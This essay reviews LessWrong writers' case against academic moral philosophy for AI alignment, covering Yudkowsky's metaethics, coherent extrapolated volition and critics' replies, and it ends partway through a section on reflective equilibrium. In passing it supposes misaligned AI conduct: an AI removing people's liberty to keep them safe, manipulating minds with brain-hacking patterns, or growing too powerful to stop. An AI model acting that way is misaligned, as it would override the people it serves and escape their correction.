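# LessWrong's case against academic moral philosophy as a guide to aligning AI

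## What did LessWrong writers object to in academic philosophy, and what did they want instead?

LessWrong is an internet forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. It opened in 2009 with a long series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson also posted. In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Luke Muehlhauser, who was writing a philosophy blog when he joined LessWrong, was running the institute by 2012.

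The institute wanted to find out how to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity. Researchers now call this problem alignment. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky distinguished the question of whether anyone can build a human-equivalent mind from the question of whether such a mind would benefit the world. Muehlhauser and Helm later put the worry in its usual form, which is that an AI that improves its own design could become too powerful for anyone to stop, and the result could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours. The builders therefore have to specify the AI's goals at some point. "Do what is right" is the obvious candidate, but it is useless as an instruction until somebody says what "right" means.

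Moral philosophers have worked on that for a long time, in two branches. Normative ethics is the study of which acts, rules or outcomes are right or good. It covers questions such as whether lying is ever acceptable and whether some rules hold whatever the consequences. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them so. Someone who argues that torture is wrong because of the suffering it causes is doing normative ethics, and someone who asks whether "torture is wrong" states a fact or expresses a feeling is doing metaethics. A builder seems to need normative ethics to supply the content of the goal and metaethics to explain what would make that content correct. In *What is Metaethics?*, Muehlhauser (2011) warned readers not to confuse either branch with the anthropology of moral belief, which is the study of what people *think* is right.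 That distinction later became a problem for his own proposals.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both looked at academic philosophy and mostly advised their readers against studying it.

### Black boxes with symbols on them

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *Against Modal Logics*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. He wanted philosophers to reduce mental concepts to cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which a mind produces judgements. The difficult part is describing such a procedure without using the concept being explained, and his main charge was that philosophers hardly ever do this, or even try.

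His example was possibility. Modal logic adds symbols for "possibly" and "necessarily" to ordinary logic, and the standard way to give those symbols a meaning, which the philosopher Saul Kripke developed around 1960, uses possible worlds: complete ways that things might have been. Written out, the definitions are:

- ◇p ("possibly p") is true at a world w if p is true at *some* world accessible from w.
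- □p ("necessarily p") is true at w if p is true at *every* world accessible from w.

Modal logics are precise, and logicians can prove theorems with them, but Yudkowsky objects that they don't explain the word "possible". They define it using a collection of worlds, and the worlds in that collection are, roughly, the possible ones. He described a thinker who sets out to analyse "could" and ends up with the set of "realizable" worlds that follow from a starting state under physical law, where "realizable" needs as much explaining as "could" did. He called this bouncing off the problem. On his reading, each new modal logic marks a place where a philosopher's brain runs a procedure that nobody has examined, and the notation makes the failure look rigorous.

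Yudkowsky couldn't stop there, because he had to build an AI out of electrons in the actual world, and "I can't order a possible transistor." If a machine reasons about possibility, it does so because labelling some of its internal representations "possible" helps it predict and steer the actual world. A chess program, for example, generates the positions that its available moves would produce, scores them and picks a move. The program contains data structures and a rule for producing them, but no merely possible chessboards. A similar account of how people use the word "could" would have satisfied him. He thought such work was rare, and his examples were the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who gave causation a mathematical structure, and Gary Drescher, an AI researcher turned philosopher.

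Yudkowsky also complained that philosophy "doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments." Someone building an AI, he argued, must settle a question, implement the answer, and then find out, "possibly fatally", whether it was right. His test case was the debate over whether zombies, imagined beings physically identical to people but with no conscious experience, are possible. Philosophers still disagree about this question, which Yudkowsky thought fairly simple, and he concluded that a field still stuck on it would not get to the hard ones in time. His argument works only if the zombie question is as easy as he thought, and a reader who finds it hard will conclude that philosophers were right to keep it open.

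Commenters disagreed, and some made good points. One compared modal logics to non-Euclidean geometries, because logicians first developed the different modal logics as purely formal systems with different axioms. The commenter added that an AI theorist will want to reason about causation, consistency and perhaps obligation, which are distinct modal notions. That seems correct, so the number of modal logics is poor evidence that philosophers don't want reductions. Tyrrell McAllister's diagnosis is probably better. McAllister argued that philosophers see the need to fill the black boxes but can't agree on what would fill them, so they share only a vocabulary. McAllister suspected that only a working AI would ever settle such a dispute. Another reader said Kripke had already shown that possible worlds are just states of information. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain how to represent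 one in a program.

Hanson gave the standard reply to critics of a field, which is that they should show everyone a better tradition. Yudkowsky's answer included his most direct remark about ethics in the discussion. He imagined philosophers asking why he had ignored all their work on metaethics, and replied that it was "incommensurable" with the kind of philosophy an AI researcher needs. He allowed that some of them might have done useful work, but said this didn't help him if he had to wade through all of philosophy to find it. This objection is about the effort of searching, and is much weaker than the claim that there is nothing worth finding. One commenter asked how likely it was that the good tenth of philosophy would not be worth the search. Another hoped that Yudkowsky was trying to minimise the number of philosophical problems he had to be right about, which may be the most practical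 suggestion in the thread for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the stakes.

### A diseased discipline

Muehlhauser had spent thousands of hours reading philosophical literature, so his agreement carried more weight than another outsider's would have. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (Muehlhauser, 2011) dismissed continental and postmodern philosophy in one paragraph and devoted the rest to analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities. He thought analytic philosophy was clearer and more rigorous, but built around intuition, which he considered a bad tool.

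In the method Muehlhauser had in mind, a philosopher proposes a definition, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and other philosophers look for a case where the definition conflicts with intuition. For example, a man who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, yet most people hesitate to say that he *knows* it. Edmund Gettier published cases like this in 1963, and philosophers have been revising the definition and finding counterexamples to the revisions ever since. Muehlhauser called these a confused set of non-problems. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy* (2013), his answer to a podcast host who had criticised LessWrong's attitude, he argued that psychological results show brains don't store concepts as lists of necessary and sufficient conditions. A philosopher who looks for a list with no counterexamples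 may therefore spend years looking for something that doesn't exist.

That is a decent argument against searching for definitions, but much of ethics doesn't consist of that. For example, people who argue about whether distance weakens the duty to help a stranger do rely on intuitions about cases, but they aren't trying to define "duty".

The more surprising part of the 2011 post is its treatment of naturalism, the view, which philosophers associate with W. V. Quine, that philosophy is continuous with science and should use its results. Naturalists were Muehlhauser's obvious allies. He granted that many of them understand the basics, including that intuitions come from cognitive algorithms, and he still rated their output below that of behavioural economics, neuroscience, AI or statistics. He offered several hypotheses about why:

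- They use up their time defending the basics against colleagues who reject them, and re-interpreting Hume and Dewey.
- Their training anchors them to traditional ideas when they would do better to start afresh.
- Many have no background in cognitive science, so they don't know how their main instrument works, or in AI, which "keeps you honest" because a programmer can't write a confused concept in code.
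- Journals favour established debates. A paper on whether intuitions can solve Gettier's problem has a better chance than one on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself.

The last point was probably true in 2011. It explains a gap in the literature, but it doesn't imply that philosophers would do the work badly if editors wanted it. The list as a whole and the percentages rest on one well-read person's impressions, not on any count. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that he filtered out the 95% of philosophy that wasn't useful to him, and in 2013 he guessed that 99% of philosophy is "crap", compared with 88% of physics.

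Despite his harsh title, he credited Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett with good, cutting-edge work, and noted that Pearl had built on earlier philosophical accounts of causation. In the 2013 reply he also credited Hume and Frege, who made progress without modern psychology. He objected to the profession's methods, but wrote in 2011 that "many important problems are fundamentally philosophical problems" and that nobody can avoid philosophy. A commenter who identified himself as a professional philosopher agreed that LessWrong's readers could healthily ignore most of the profession, and asked for a list of the forum's own ideas that philosophers might use.

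Both posts attack philosophy as a whole and neither is about ethics, so the reader has to infer the case against moral philosophy: philosophers rely on intuitions without studying what produces them, and ethicists rely on intuitions as much as anyone, so ethics has the same problem. The writers clearly accepted this inference. When a reader of *What is Metaethics?* called the field's categories bizarre, Muehlhauser replied "welcome to a diseased discipline." But neither he nor Yudkowsky took a serious argument in normative ethics and showed where it goes wrong. In 2013 Muehlhauser made an exception within ethics for the small literature on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. He said his institute was going to "steal" its proposals to see whether they helped with Friendly AI.

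### Pearl and Kahneman in place of Plato and Kant

Muehlhauser advised anyone with a hard new problem to search cognitive science and AI first, or else to attack the problem directly while thinking "like a cognitive scientist and AI programmer." A traditional philosopher treats the intuition that the man with the stopped clock lacks knowledge as evidence about knowledge, whereas Muehlhauser treats it as a product of the brain that needs explaining like any other. Sometimes explaining which cognitive algorithm makes a question seem deep leaves nothing to answer, which LessWrong writers call dissolving the question.

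Muehlhauser (2011), in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, used the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air but not if it means an experience in someone's head, and once those meanings are separated, there is nothing about the tree left to dispute. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain how brains come to label things "right".

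Muehlhauser wanted to keep some academic habits, such as short articles, standard terms and proper citation. He complained that Yudkowsky's best work was spread across hundreds of blog posts and written in a private vocabulary. He also told readers that for a problem in epistemology or morality "you'll need to read philosophy", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2011 post.

By December 2012 he had a syllabus. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant*, proposed that students begin with formal methods of the sort Pearl made famous and with the science of human reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to create. He listed twelve exchanges, among them:

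| Teach more | Teach less |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rationality, heuristics and biases | informal "critical thinking skills" |
| psychology of concepts, machine learning | conceptual analysis |
| psychology of choice | philosophy of free will |
| cognitive psychology and neuroscience | philosophy of mind from before 1980 |
| moral psychology, decision theory, game theory | intuitionist moral philosophy |

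The core reading was eight books on logic, computation, AI, scientific reasoning, psychology, neuroscience and physics. None is a work of ethics; the closest is a psychology handbook with material on moral judgement. After that, students could tackle the big questions, and Muehlhauser bet that they would get further than students taught with Plato and Kant. They might then also read twentieth-century analytic philosophy, once their training had made them unlikely to pick up its habits.

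The headings are only "more" and "less", though, and he pointed to that wording when replying to a philosophy teacher who he thought might be reading too much into the post. He told a reader that he had in mind amateurs and students of mathematics and computer science who might do Friendly AI research, and he wasn't trying to reform universities. That makes the ethics row matter more, because these people would have to decide what goals the machine should have.

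Muehlhauser's evidence that philosophers needed the new syllabus was thin. He had looked at introductory courses in five leading American departments, and the first version of his post also quoted abstracts from philosophy journals with sarcastic remarks. Rob Bensinger, a reader, responded with abstracts from the 2012 volume of *Noûs*, a top general journal. At least one other reader went through them and concluded that Muehlhauser's selection wasn't representative. The philosophy teacher had written that his own graduate training was already of the Pearl and Kahneman kind, and Muehlhauser replied that such training was unusual.

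Bayesian reasoning heads the table because it is supposed to supply the discipline that intuition lacks. A Bayesian treats belief as a matter of degree and has an exact rule for revising it. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The same reasoning applies to intuitions. Suppose you start at even odds that some practice is wrong, and it feels wrong to you. If you would have that feeling 90% of the time when a practice is wrong and 10% of the time when it isn't, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If you would have it 80% of the time even when the practice is fine, they rise only to 9 to 8, so the feeling is almost no evidence. Psychology matters here because it can show that a feeling has causes unrelated to its subject. *What is Metaethics?* cites experiments in which a faint bad smell, or the smell of fresh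 bread, affected people's moral judgements.

Psychology is a less solid base than Muehlhauser made it sound. One of his readers asked in 2013 what follows for philosophy if most of psychology is "crap" as well, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known findings about small influences on judgement. A worse problem, which better experiments won't fix, is that somebody has to supply the two percentages. You can check past intuitions about the weather or a diagnosis against what happened. But to learn how often people feel that a practice is wrong when it really is, you need some other way to tell which practices are wrong. A commenter on the curriculum asked, "What can you compare morality to but itself?"

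Decision theory also leaves open what an agent should value. In its standard form, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. Good Bayesian training improves the probabilities, but the theory takes the values as given, so an agent who wants only paperclips can follow it perfectly. Normative ethics is largely a debate about what those values should be.

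### From what people judge to what is right

A newcomer to the site who had studied cognitive science objected under the curriculum post that people's psychology may lead them to judge in a certain way, but that doesn't make their judgements correct, so moral psychology can't substitute for ethics. Substituting decision theory for ethics, the newcomer added, would sidestep the question of whether consequences are what matters. The objection is a version of David Hume's point that no set of claims about what *is* yields, by itself, a claim about what *ought* to be.

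Another reader answered for Muehlhauser that students would learn moral psychology to understand where moral intuitions come from, and that nobody was proposing to adopt it as a moral theory. The newcomer accepted this but said it still left out the purpose of ethics, which is to work out what people should do or how to improve their intuitions by argument. When the other reader pointed to decision theory and game theory, the newcomer replied that these would bring in ethical assumptions that philosophers still dispute. The newcomer had the stronger argument. Knowing where an intuition comes from can give you a reason to distrust it, but to reach a verdict you need a view about which origins are bad, and that view is already partly moral. *Can Psychologists Tell Us Anything About Morality?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that the best ethical theories will probably mix fact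 and value. If so, Muehlhauser was right to add the psychology but should not have cut the moral philosophy.

Eighteen months earlier, in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser had argued that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" disappears once speakers explain what they mean by "ought". "If you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn" means only that eating less will make you likelier to get what you want, which is an ordinary factual claim. "You ought to do this" might mean that the act tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, or that a fully informed and rational agent who counted everyone's interests equally would approve of it. Those are factual claims too, though difficult ones. If the speaker means something outside the natural world, such as God's command, Muehlhauser thought the word refers to nothing, so no gap remains in that case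 either.

This answers Hume's logical point, because the "ought" follows from facts once you fix a definition, but it doesn't help much with choosing the definition. The act that is best for well-being might not be the one an ideal agent would approve of, so an AI builder has to pick one definition or find something better. Having a desire isn't enough to establish an "ought" either. When a reader of the 2013 reply claimed that an "ought" follows as soon as you specify a desire, another pointed out that we condemn some people for acting on their desires.

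Muehlhauser suspected that no definition a person stipulates for "ought" ever matches what that person means by it, since people can't inspect their own concepts. He also warned that a world rebuilt around our current best guess about our values would probably not be one we wanted. He proposed "empathic metaethics", which would decode the cognitive algorithms behind a person's moral questions and then answer them. He promised to start on it in his next few posts but never wrote them. He closed the series only in 2017, with a high-level summary of some initial thoughts adapted from a report for his new employer, the Open Philanthropy Project (lukeprog, 2017, *No-Nonsense Metaethics*). So when the curriculum advised future Friendly AI researchers to read less moral philosophy, he had not yet written the part of his theory from which they were meant to learn what is right.

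## What did Yudkowsky's Metaethics Sequence put in place of moral philosophy?

Yudkowsky published his own account of "right" in the Metaethics Sequence, three years before Muehlhauser promised one. LessWrong's *Metaethics* index dates the Sequence's posts to between June and August 2008. The central post, *The Meaning of Right*, is from late July. According to LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky later worried that the Sequence had failed to convey its main point.

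Yudkowsky starts by asking how a brain comes to label things "right", rather than what is right. He knows this is a different question, since it belongs to cognitive science and has no moral content, but he expects the answer to make the original question easier.

### From a railway track to a planning machine

In Yudkowsky's example, a train is heading for a child tied to the track, and flipping a switch will stop it. Flipping the switch is right, and so is pulling a string attached to it or pressing a button that tugs on the string, because value passes backward from effects to their causes. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could hold a morality in which we should save the child but not flip the switch, and should pull the string but not press the button. Even when he seriously doubted whether human life had any value, this possibility never occurred to him.

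Asking "why?" takes you along the same chain toward the child. You press the button to pull the string, pull the string to flip the switch, and flip the switch so that the child lives. But why should the child live? You could say that the child may grow up to be a useful trading partner, and then somebody can ask why that matters. If you appeal to a general rule that children should live, they can ask where the rule came from. If every "should" comes from an earlier "should", it is hard to see how anything gets labeled "should" at all.

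At this point Yudkowsky turns to the procedure that hands out the labels. He describes a simple machine for saving children, which works the way many AI planning programs do:

1. It starts from the actions it can take now and marks every situation they lead to as "reachable". This label spreads forward in time.
2. It starts from situations in which the child lives and marks every situation that leads to one of them as "leads-to-child-living". This label spreads backward.
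3. Where the two labels meet, there is a chain of actions running from the present to the child's survival, and the machine carries it out.

The labels' names don't affect how the machine behaves, so the programmer could just as well call the first one "Xybliz." Yudkowsky proposes that "should" is how a much larger algorithm of this general kind feels to the person running it.

The comparison suits some moral views better than others. Suppose the only way to stop the train is to push a bystander in front of it. Many people think the value of saving the child does not pass back to the push. Yudkowsky's "all else being equal" allows for this case, and a planner could handle it by labelling acts as well as outcomes. But he says little about it beyond remarking that duty-based ethics is only slightly less consequentialist than consequentialism, and much of normative ethics is about which acts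 are not justified by their good outcomes.

### Computed properties

People also reason about rightness as if it were an ordinary attribute of things. They notice that Martha and Fred have a duty to look after their child, and that Jane and Bob do too, and conclude that parents in general have this duty. This reasoning looks like a mistake if rightness is only a label in the brain.

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to remainders. He imagines a brain that automatically labels any group of objects with the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of 17 would look "2-ish", because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, and so would a group of 2. Someone with this brain who couldn't count might mistake 2-ishness for a physical quality like electric charge. But the 17 objects are still 2-ish rather than 3-ish, whoever is looking. A well-defined computation has a well-defined output, so a claim about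 that output can be true or false even though 2-ishness is not a physical property.

For a human being, the computation behind "right" covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great many other things. It also includes the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them, so your present values only approximate it. People can therefore make moral errors. Slave owners, for example, could have been wrong about what their own morality implied. Nobody can write the computation down, because it is too large and its owner can't inspect it.

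Yudkowsky asks people who say we know nothing about morality how they know that "do whatever Emperor Ming says" isn't all there is to it. If they reject that rule, they are using some knowledge of what morality is like.

### The pill that makes you want to kill

If my brain computes what is right, it seems that changing my brain would change what is right. Yudkowsky had prepared his reply to this objection a month earlier in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), which discusses old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster finds her attractive because he thinks attractiveness depends only on her. We can correct Fred by saying that attractiveness takes two inputs, an admirer and a person admired. Or we can say that each admirer has a separate one-input function, so that Fred's gives the woman a score of 5 and the monster's gives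 her 0.01. Everyone, including the monster, can agree on both scores.

The word "right" has the same two readings:

- **Two-place:** right(person, act). Look up the person's current values, then apply them to the act.
- **One-place:** right(act). Ask whether the act kills anyone, whether it leaves people happy and free, and so on. No person goes in as an input.

Yudkowsky means the one-place version of "right". If someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people, killing is still wrong, and you have become someone who wants to do wrong. On the two-place reading, killing would become right for you once the pill took effect. Your brain determines which function you mean by "right", but evaluating that function doesn't involve checking your brain again.

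This solution matches how most people would judge the case, but good arguments change what people want too. Under the theory, a change made by argument is a discovery and a change made by the pill is damage, so somebody has to distinguish the two. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, takes up this problem in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. The page points out that a superintelligence looking for anything that changes a human mind might find rotating patterns of pixels that hack the brain. The remedy is to use the standards we would endorse for telling valid arguments from mere influences. Those standards are part of the same unwritten function, so a programmer would need at least a rough account of good moral reasoning before extrapolating anyone's.

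### Moore's open question, and minds that no argument can move

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be identical to any natural property, such as producing pleasure. Someone who grants that an act produces pleasure can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "produces pleasure", that question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Yudkowsky identifies rightness with a computation, so Moore would ask him why that computation is right.

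Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big computation" refer to the same thing. If you could write out what each stands for, the question would become "why does A equal A?", but nobody can do this, so it seems open. *By Which It May Be Judged* (Yudkowsky, 2012) adds that even a complete and correct description of the function would leave you wondering whether it was *really* right, since the description wouldn't be in your brain's own format. Arbital's version is that the identity may take a lot of thought to see. Philosophers often answer Moore in a similar way, noting that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. An open question therefore doesn't refute an identity, but it doesn't support one either, so the case for Yudkowsky's identification has to come from how well it fits the rest of what we believe about morality.

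The Sequence also denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, and a little grey man who climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in physics rules this out, so for any argument there is a possible mind that rejects it. A neutral judge with no assumptions is not possible either, because removing everything a mind starts with would leave only a rock.

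This argument does less damage to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, than it might seem to. A realist can accept that some minds ignore good arguments, because some possible minds would ignore good arguments in physics too. Yudkowsky draws the parallel himself, with two reasoners who see four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other, who has stranger starting assumptions, puts it at 2/7, but both obey the rules of probability. The argument does undermine the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI will work out morality and act on it, whatever its builders did. Yudkowsky held a version of that hope in 1996.

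### Coherent extrapolated volition

*The Meaning of Right* has no theory of which acts are right, and readers are supposed to go back to arguing about that as before. A programmer can't just keep arguing, because an AI needs a goal that someone can specify. Yudkowsky already had a candidate, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Yudkowsky (2004) introduced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him, since he would ask for box B if he knew. Under CEV, an AI should apply the same reasoning to all of humanity. It should work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and act where those wishes agree.

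Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when a man won't want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

All three count more heavily against doing something than against refraining. Suppose our remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

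Yudkowsky argues against giving an AI a list of moral principles instead of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He supposes, for illustration, that human values have 245 components and that the programmers capture ten of them. The AI would then sacrifice the other 235 whenever they conflicted with those ten, and might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also be wrong about the ten. CEV is only a starting procedure, and if humanity's extrapolated wish is for something else, the AI should replace CEV with that.

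It does need a rule for combining people's wishes, though, and choosing the rule is a moral question. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* refers to a scheme of Nick Bostrom's in which representatives of different views bargain as if in a parliament. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in the version where, if bargaining fails, a lottery picks one participant as dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a Hell for everyone else, Heaven is worth +1 to an ordinary person, and Hell is worth −100. An ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is then:

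0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would be better off giving up all the resources in exchange for a promise of no Hell. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways". Arbital had already recommended CEV only for a project's second AI, after a more limited first one had dealt with the immediate danger.

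### Do Bob and Sally disagree?

The philosopher Richard Chappell made the best-known objection to the theory. Bob says abortion is wrong, and Sally says it isn't. If "wrong" refers to Bob's computation when Bob says it and to Sally's when she says it, they are talking about different things and can both be right. But people plainly disagree about abortion, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

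In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that Bob can be wrong about his own morality. The computation is like a short program whose output takes a lot of work to discover. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or his idea of a person may rest on confusions about consciousness. He may have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't count, without noticing that it still sways him. Bob and Sally can also reasonably presume that their computations are close enough to give the same answer on abortion. If so, at least one of them is mistaken, and they have something to argue about.

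If Bob's and Sally's computations really do differ on this question, Yudkowsky says, they only think they disagree. A paperclip maximiser (an AI that wants only more paperclips) and a pencil maximiser would be in this position. They do different things, but there is no question on which either is mistaken. He advises against ever saying this about another human being.

Chappell answered in the comments that he had meant the harder case. He thought Bob and Sally would still disagree in that case, and that denying this was a significant drawback for a theory. He also described a Bob so stubborn that no fact or argument could move him. Chappell wants to say that this Bob is mistaken. It isn't clear that Yudkowsky can say so if the standard is what Bob would believe after hearing all the arguments.

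I think Yudkowsky has the better argument about error, and Chappell has the better argument about disagreement. Yudkowsky can still say that the paperclip maximiser does wrong, because "wrong" is our word and refers to our function, but he can't say that it has made a mistake. Most people can probably accept that about a paperclip maximiser, but it is much harder to accept about a neighbour, so how acceptable his view is depends a lot on how similar people's underlying values are.

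### Would people converge?

The Sequence offers less argument for expecting agreement than it needs. Yudkowsky's main reason is that humans share a common psychology. For example, if three people find a pie, all of them will think of giving each person a third. But he wrote that our conclusions after a million years of thought might be much closer than they are now, and added, "Or it might not." The reply to Chappell works only to the extent that our conclusions would be closer.

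Commenters offered counterexamples to Yudkowsky's claim that people's values would converge under extrapolation. One avoided steak out of uncertainty about whether cows fear death, and asked another whether some fact about cattle brains might bring them to agree. The other accepted all the suggested facts and still thought that eating steak was a good idea. Someone else asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. In the comments on *By Which It May Be Judged*, a reader worried that human intuitions might already diverge too widely for humanity to have any coherent extrapolated volition. These examples show that the claim is empirical and that Yudkowsky hadn't tested it. They don't prove that people wouldn't converge, because nobody has carried out the extrapolation.

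According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone whatever people don't agree on. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, and the AI can prevent that without settling disagreements about pizza toppings. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had defined it badly. This policy seems sensible for paperclips and pizza toppings, but on issues in between, such as abortion and the treatment of animals, leaving things alone already favours one side.

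Some LessWrong readers also objected that Yudkowsky states his theory as a human speaking for human values, when metaethics ought to describe moral language from outside. Yudkowsky says it really is better to do right than to make paperclips, because "better" is another output of the human moral function. A paperclip maximiser could write a parallel essay concluding that saving lives is "unclippy". Yudkowsky would reply that nobody can speak from outside all values, because only a rock is outside them. But he doesn't need a neutral judge to give a neutral description, such as the one on Arbital, which says that for each person at each moment, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating that person. Put like that, the theory sounds a lot more like relativism, and the 2008 posts sound more reassuring partly because they are written from a human point of view.

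### Wei Dai's random walk

The objections so far concern differences between people, but Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, doubted that even one person's morality has a definite output. Yudkowsky had summed up his view in a 2012 post as the claim that morality is logic. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai (2012) replied that moral reasoning is more like literary criticism than mathematics. Once a mathematician has checked a proof in a consistent system, nobody needs to worry that another proof will establish the opposite, whereas moral arguments get reversed by other moral arguments all the time. Dai wrote that, for all we know, a person thinking about fairness may just be taking a random walk, and would reach entirely different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or mood.

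If that is true, the analogy with remainders fails. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 in whatever order you count them, but "what I would conclude after hearing every argument" might have no single answer. Yudkowsky's theory avoids contradiction because his definition covers the extrapolation only as far as it is coherent, and the lack of a single answer would count as "spread" in CEV. But if the spread is large, "right" has no settled meaning in the cases where people most want guidance.

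The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) presented Dai's arguments as ones Dai considered decisive, but Dai said only, in the comments, that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and that it may turn out to be impossible. A commenter called RobbBB defended Yudkowsky by comparing us to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned badly about numbers and quarrelled over them, though careful mathematics was possible all along. Dai answered that researchers looking for the right decision theory can at least expect it to be simple, which guides their search, but nobody expects human values to be simple.

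Yudkowsky joined in and conceded that he had not given morality an "effective description", meaning one precise enough to compute with. He said that in his own moral arguments he appeals to implicit reasons that he hopes other people share. Dai then asked how the parts of the theory fit together, and in particular what algorithm turns moral arguments and implicit reasons into a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an AI could maximise. Yudkowsky had made the same black-box complaint about modal logic in 2008, and it seems just as fair here.

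### Where philosophers would put it

RobbBB broke Yudkowsky's view into three claims: precise versions of words like "fair" are reasonable candidates for what we mean, they commit us to nothing magical, and it is useful to keep talking in moral terms. Another reader pointed out that the moral philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson would accept all three.

Arbital also lists Railton and Jackson among the closest precursors, along with the economist John Harsanyi and the method of reflective equilibrium. Railton and Harsanyi held ideal-advisor theories, which are closely related to ideal-observer theories. On these theories, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed and thinking clearly. The example of Fred and the diamond applies the same idea to an AI. Jackson's moral functionalism holds that moral words get their meaning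 from the whole network of everyday moral beliefs, as revised after people had argued it through, and that "right" refers to whatever ordinary property best fits that network. Yudkowsky's vast computation, which includes arguments people haven't yet heard, is hard to distinguish from Jackson's view.

Arbital classes the view as cognitivist, because moral claims can be true or false, and externalist, because an agent can be perfectly rational and remain unmoved by them. Several philosophers told Yudkowsky that his one-place "right" resembled what Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every situation we imagine. The comparison has some merit, because the pill example depends on holding the reference of "right" fixed while the speaker's brain changes. Yudkowsky resisted it in *By Which It May Be Judged* because he cared about fairness itself and not about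 the word. *The Meaning of Right* doesn't mention Brandt, Harsanyi, Railton or Jackson, who had all published their theories by 1998.

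## Is academic philosophy really of no use to people building AI?

Muehlhauser defended philosophy in March 2011, in the post just before *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*. He told LessWrong's readers that they need not avoid philosophy, because they were already doing a familiar kind of it. Followers of Quine's naturalism had held the forum's standard positions for half a century, including that nobody has a free will that escapes causation and that philosophers have no special faculty of insight. Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central collection of philosophy in this style, and Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers were producing it.

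Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the shared ancestry was unimportant. He said that declaring evolution true is different from doing evolutionary biology, and he thought Quine's followers had only got as far as saying that biases affect philosophers. He asked for one philosophical question that any of them had dissolved into a cognitive algorithm, preferably in a way LessWrong hadn't already seen. Muehlhauser objected that philosophers do other useful things, as Yudkowsky himself had done in most of his posts, and listed more than twenty contributions.

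### The list and Yudkowsky's answers

The entry closest to Friendly AI was reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described and John Rawls made famous in ethics. You start with some general principles and some judgements about particular cases. Where they clash, you revise whichever you are less sure of, until everything fits. Muehlhauser told Yudkowsky that the idea "plays a central role in your plan for Friendly AI", since CEV depends on what people would want after more thought, and that thought would have to involve something like this adjustment. Philosophers have spent decades studying what can go wrong with the method. For example, people who start from different judgements may reach different conclusions, and a bad starting judgement may survive the process. Readers had raised much the same worries about CEV, so a designer would want to know that literature.

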